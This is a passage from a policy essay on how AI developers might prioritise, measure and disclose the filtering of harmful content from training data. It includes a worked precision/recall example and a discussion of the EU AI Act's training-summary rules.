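The formula still relies on judgments of severity and value, which are partly moral. Developers also have to guess the effect of removing each kind of harmful text, because the experiments on language models have mostly treated it as one category. If developers write their guesses down, other people can see them and disagree.

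### Dividing the budget by prevalence

If a developer divided its budget according to the rates of toxic content in Common Crawl, about half would go to sexual content and 5% to hate and violence. Known CSAM would get about $1 for every $78,000 spent on images marked NSFW, because LAION found 2,236 links to it in a dataset with about 175 million such images.

Counting pages also makes work on pornography look unusually productive, because pornography is common and classifiers detect it well. A count gives a guide to suicide methods the same weight as a racy description of an actress. A team could therefore report millions of removals without removing a single such guide.

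A developer should pay for hash matching to detect CSAM before applying this formula, because of CSAM's legal status and the harm to the children in the pictures. The formula can then divide the remaining money among the other categories.

For those categories, the developer should measure prevalence after running the filters that need little compute. In FineWeb, for example, self-inflicted harm had become more common than sexual content, so dividing effort according to the raw crawl would direct some of it at pages that had already been removed.

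### An example with a billion pages

Suppose a developer runs HarmFormer, the whole-page classifier, on 1 billion raw pages. The table combines the rates that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl with the precision and recall they reported for HarmFormer. The calculation is only an illustration and isn't in their paper.

| Harm | Toxic pages | Toxic pages removed | Toxic pages missed | Pages wrongly removed |
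|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 22 million | 19.4 million | 2.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Self-inflicted harm | 9 million | 7.9 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Illegal activities | 8 million | 6.0 million | 2.0 million | 1.8 million |
| Ideological harm | 2 million | 1.1 million | 0.9 million | 0.6 million |
| Hate and violence | 2 million | 0.9 million | 1.1 million | 0.6 million |

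The filter for sexual content wrongly removes about one page for every 12 toxic ones. The filter for hate and violence wrongly removes about two for every three. A filter is worth using only if

benefit of removing a toxic page ÷ cost of losing a harmless one > (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

The right-hand side is 0.09 for sexual content and 0.7 for hate and violence. The hate and violence filter could still be worthwhile, since many people would give up a harmless page to remove one that promotes racial hatred. But most of HarmFormer's mistakes are news reports, which are probably more useful for training than the average web page.

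Precision would probably be lower on a real crawl, because Mendu and colleagues left most of the safe pages out of their test. If HarmFormer also wrongly flagged one ordinary page in a thousand for each category, filtering each category would remove roughly another million harmless pages. Precision for sexual content would fall from 92% to 88%, but precision for hate and violence would fall from 59% to 35% because that category is rarer. Filtering for hate and violence would then be worthwhile only if removing a harmful page did at least 1.8 times as much good as losing a harmless page did harm.

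### Spending the next dollar

In this example, the filter for sexual content removes 22 times as many toxic pages as the one for hate and violence. That ratio would matter to a developer that could run only one of them, but a developer that already runs both should look at what each still misses. Halving the misses would catch another 1.3 million sexual pages or 560,000 hateful and violent ones. At equal cost, improving the hate and violence filter would be the better choice if removing a hateful or violent page did at least 2.4 times as much good as removing a sexual one.

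Lowering the threshold is the easiest way to catch more, but it suits sexual content much better than hate. Among a billion Common Crawl pages, about 5 million discuss sex and 12 million discuss hatred or violence, in both cases without promoting harm. If a lower threshold wrongly removed an extra 1% of these, the dataset would lose 50,000 pages about sex and 120,000 about hatred or violence. To catch as many extra toxic pages as the harmless ones lost, recall would have to rise by only 0.2 percentage points for sexual content, but by 6 points for hate and violence. A threshold can still be too strict for sexual content, as Stability AI found with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

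A better classifier for hate could reduce both kinds of error. If HarmFormer handled hate and violence as well as it handles illegal activities, it would remove 1.5 million of the 2 million toxic pages instead of 0.9 million, and wrongly remove about 450,000 pages instead of 610,000. More training data of the same kind probably wouldn't achieve this, because HarmFormer learned some of its mistakes from TTP, the prompted model that labelled its examples. People would need to label the pages that TTP tends to get wrong.

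### Human labelling and its cost

The labelling needed may be modest. If two people each read 5,000 borderline pages and spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 830 hours in total and cost little compared with training a large model. The labels would also be useful for testing the next classifier.

Reading abuse or descriptions of suicide for weeks can distress the people who label data. Moderators who do similar work often have precarious jobs, as Baack points out. A developer that considers only wages will underestimate the burden of labelling.

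The distress of labeling pages also varies by category. For hate, the most useful examples are news reports, histories and arguments that come close to endorsing what they describe. These are probably less unpleasant to read than a long series of explicit threats. Classifiers for pornography are already good, so having people label another 10,000 explicit pages would expose them to a lot of it for little improvement. The case for more labels is stronger for self-harm, because the expert test of TTP contained only 12 toxic pages. But the labelers would need support, and a developer should choose pages on which its classifiers disagree, so that people don't have to read the obvious cases.

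Annotators' experience and their chance to discuss hard cases also matter, as they did for Mendu and colleagues' two experts. A developer that pays inexperienced annotators by the page and gives them no time for discussion may save money but get labels no better than TTP's.

### Spending outside the dataset

Filtering should be weighed against other ways of making a model safer. For image generators, replacing the text encoder with Safe-CLIP reduced unsafe output more than removing every unsafe training image did. Friedrich and colleagues recommend filtering aggressively for nudity and sexual content, where example images have the most influence, and relying more on other measures for hate and self-harm. The evidence on self-harm is thin, but matching the measure to the category is sound advice.

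Developers can't rely on a larger model as a substitute for filtering, at least at the sizes tested. A generator with 3.6 billion parameters produced unsafe pictures 19.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the study's standard generator, which is a third of the size. When the training data contained no unsafe images, the rates were 16.3% for the larger model and 16.6% for the standard one.

For language models, the best use of filtering effort depends on whether the harm lies in what the model knows or how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is a reason to filter detailed instructions for crimes, especially if a developer can remove most of the pages on a subject. Insults are better handled by tuning the model later, and the forum thread on starvation needs both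 because it mixes instructions with encouragement.

How much effort a developer should put into filtering also depends on how it releases its model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can check every reply, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove those checks. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this makes changes to the training data the more durable protection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as a promising way to make downloadable models resist harmful retraining. A developer that publishes its model should therefore spend a larger share of its safety budget on data.

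### What developers say they filter

Developers rarely explain in their documents how they set these priorities. The table compares five such documents: Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) on Google's downloadable models, the *Beam Model Technical Report*, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and *Our Approach to Child Safety* from Runway, which makes video generators.

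| Document | Material the developer describes filtering | Reason given | Numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Pornographic or violent content, and content that breaks CSAM laws, "on a case-by-case basis" | General safety and reliability | None |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Certain personal information and other sensitive data | Privacy | None |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | NSFW content, personal data and duplicates | General safety; for duplicates, to reduce memorisation | None |
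| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Illegal content, personal information and persistent piracy sites | General quality and safety; legal compliance | None |
| Runway | Sexual content involving children or adults | To reduce the risk that its models can generate CSAM | None |

Runway gives the clearest reason for choosing one category over another, and that reason fits the evidence that generators can combine adult content with ordinary pictures of children. The other documents mostly give general aims that don't explain the developer's choice.

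Gemma 4's policy forbids the models from producing CSAM, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, but the only data filter that the Gemma 4 report specifies is for personal and sensitive information. Google may well have filtered the other material too, since the report also mentions "careful input data pre-processing". The report doesn't make clear whether Google dealt with hate speech before training, afterwards or both.

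OpenAI is most specific about copyright. It uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. For illegal content in general, it lists methods that its screening "may include", such as keywords, hash matching and classifiers, but doesn't name any harm categories.

None of the lists in the table includes self-harm, although it was the largest toxic category in FineWeb. More generally, Stranisci and colleagues write that pretraining filters most often target hateful or toxic language and explicit sexual content. Stranisci and Hardmeier point out that a developer who chooses one filter also chooses which sources of harm to overlook.

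Some developers have been more open about their thresholds. The Swiss Apertus team published the share of data it removed in each language. Amazon told Engadget that it deliberately uses a loose threshold when scanning training data for known CSAM, a choice the formula supports for cleaning a dataset.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many kinds of tasks). They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One section of the template covers the removal of illegal content, because a model could reproduce it and spread it widely.

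On filtering, the template requires only a "general description of measures taken", such as blocklists, keywords or classifiers. It mentions CSAM, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of copyrighted material. Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets or details of their internal practices. The template calls filtering "advisable" when the data is likely to contain illegal material, but it doesn't set a standard for how well a filter must work.

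This section covers only content that is illegal under EU law, which excludes much of the harmful material in web datasets. Ordinary adult pornography is generally legal, and the starvation thread may be too. Even for illegal content, a company doesn't have to state how much it removed, which threshold it used or how often its filter was wrong.

Companies have had to publish summaries since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market when the duty began, they have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict market access. The law firm Cooley notes that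 a 2026 package of amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left these powers on schedule.

The AI Office has begun enforcement. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also investigating whether companies have complied with the rule on summaries, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin that finds and grades these summaries.

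Companies published many more summaries of their training content over the course of 2026. In January, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the project had found 80, including some from all six companies, but was still missing summaries for 46 models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the researchers came across some companies' summary pages only by accident.

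The project gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Apertus got an A and an A+. Harm filtering has little effect on these grades, because only 17 of the 242 questions in Blankvoort and colleagues' scoring system concern data processing, and some of those are about copyright. A company could get a high grade for listing its sources thoroughly while revealing very little about what it filtered out.

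From December 2026, the AI Act also bans AI systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban applies to the finished system and doesn't prescribe how developers should clean their data.

### Shared rules and local thresholds

The case for shared minimum rules is strongest for material that no developer has a good reason to keep. Every company that downloads images from the open web risks collecting the same illegal files, and each decides for itself how carefully to look. Because developers reuse one another's data, one poorly checked dataset can end up in many models. A common rule could require developers to check images against hash lists of known illegal images before training on them or publishing links to them. It would also stop a company from saving money by skipping the check.

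A minimum rule could also cover disclosure. For each harm category, developers could publish the share of data they removed, the filter's threshold, and its precision, measured by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen removed pages. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from the EU template, and developers would not have to reveal the data itself.

A legal limit on the share of harmful content would work less well, because the measured share depends on the tool used. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of one image collection and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.8%, so a developer facing a 2% limit could comply just by choosing LlavaGuard. Companies may also treat a minimum as sufficient. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a model can be safe under a policy that covers only illegal content but unsafe under a broader definition.

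For lawful material, there is good reason to let the threshold depend on the model's use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether data is harmful depends on context, and that content moderation has cultural biases. A hospital's model needs frank descriptions of bodies and drugs, and a model that helps moderators has to recognise slurs. A reading tutor for young children can do without most of this. The value of harmless pages in the formula differs in each case, so the best threshold does too.

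A general-purpose model has one pretraining run and thousands of uses, so its developer can't set a separate filtering threshold for each use. But dataset publishers can keep lawful material in and attach a score for each category, so that each developer can choose what to leave out. LAION did this with its NSFW scores, which let Stability AI try two very different thresholds. This would be more useful if datasets also came with scores for violence, hate and self-harm.
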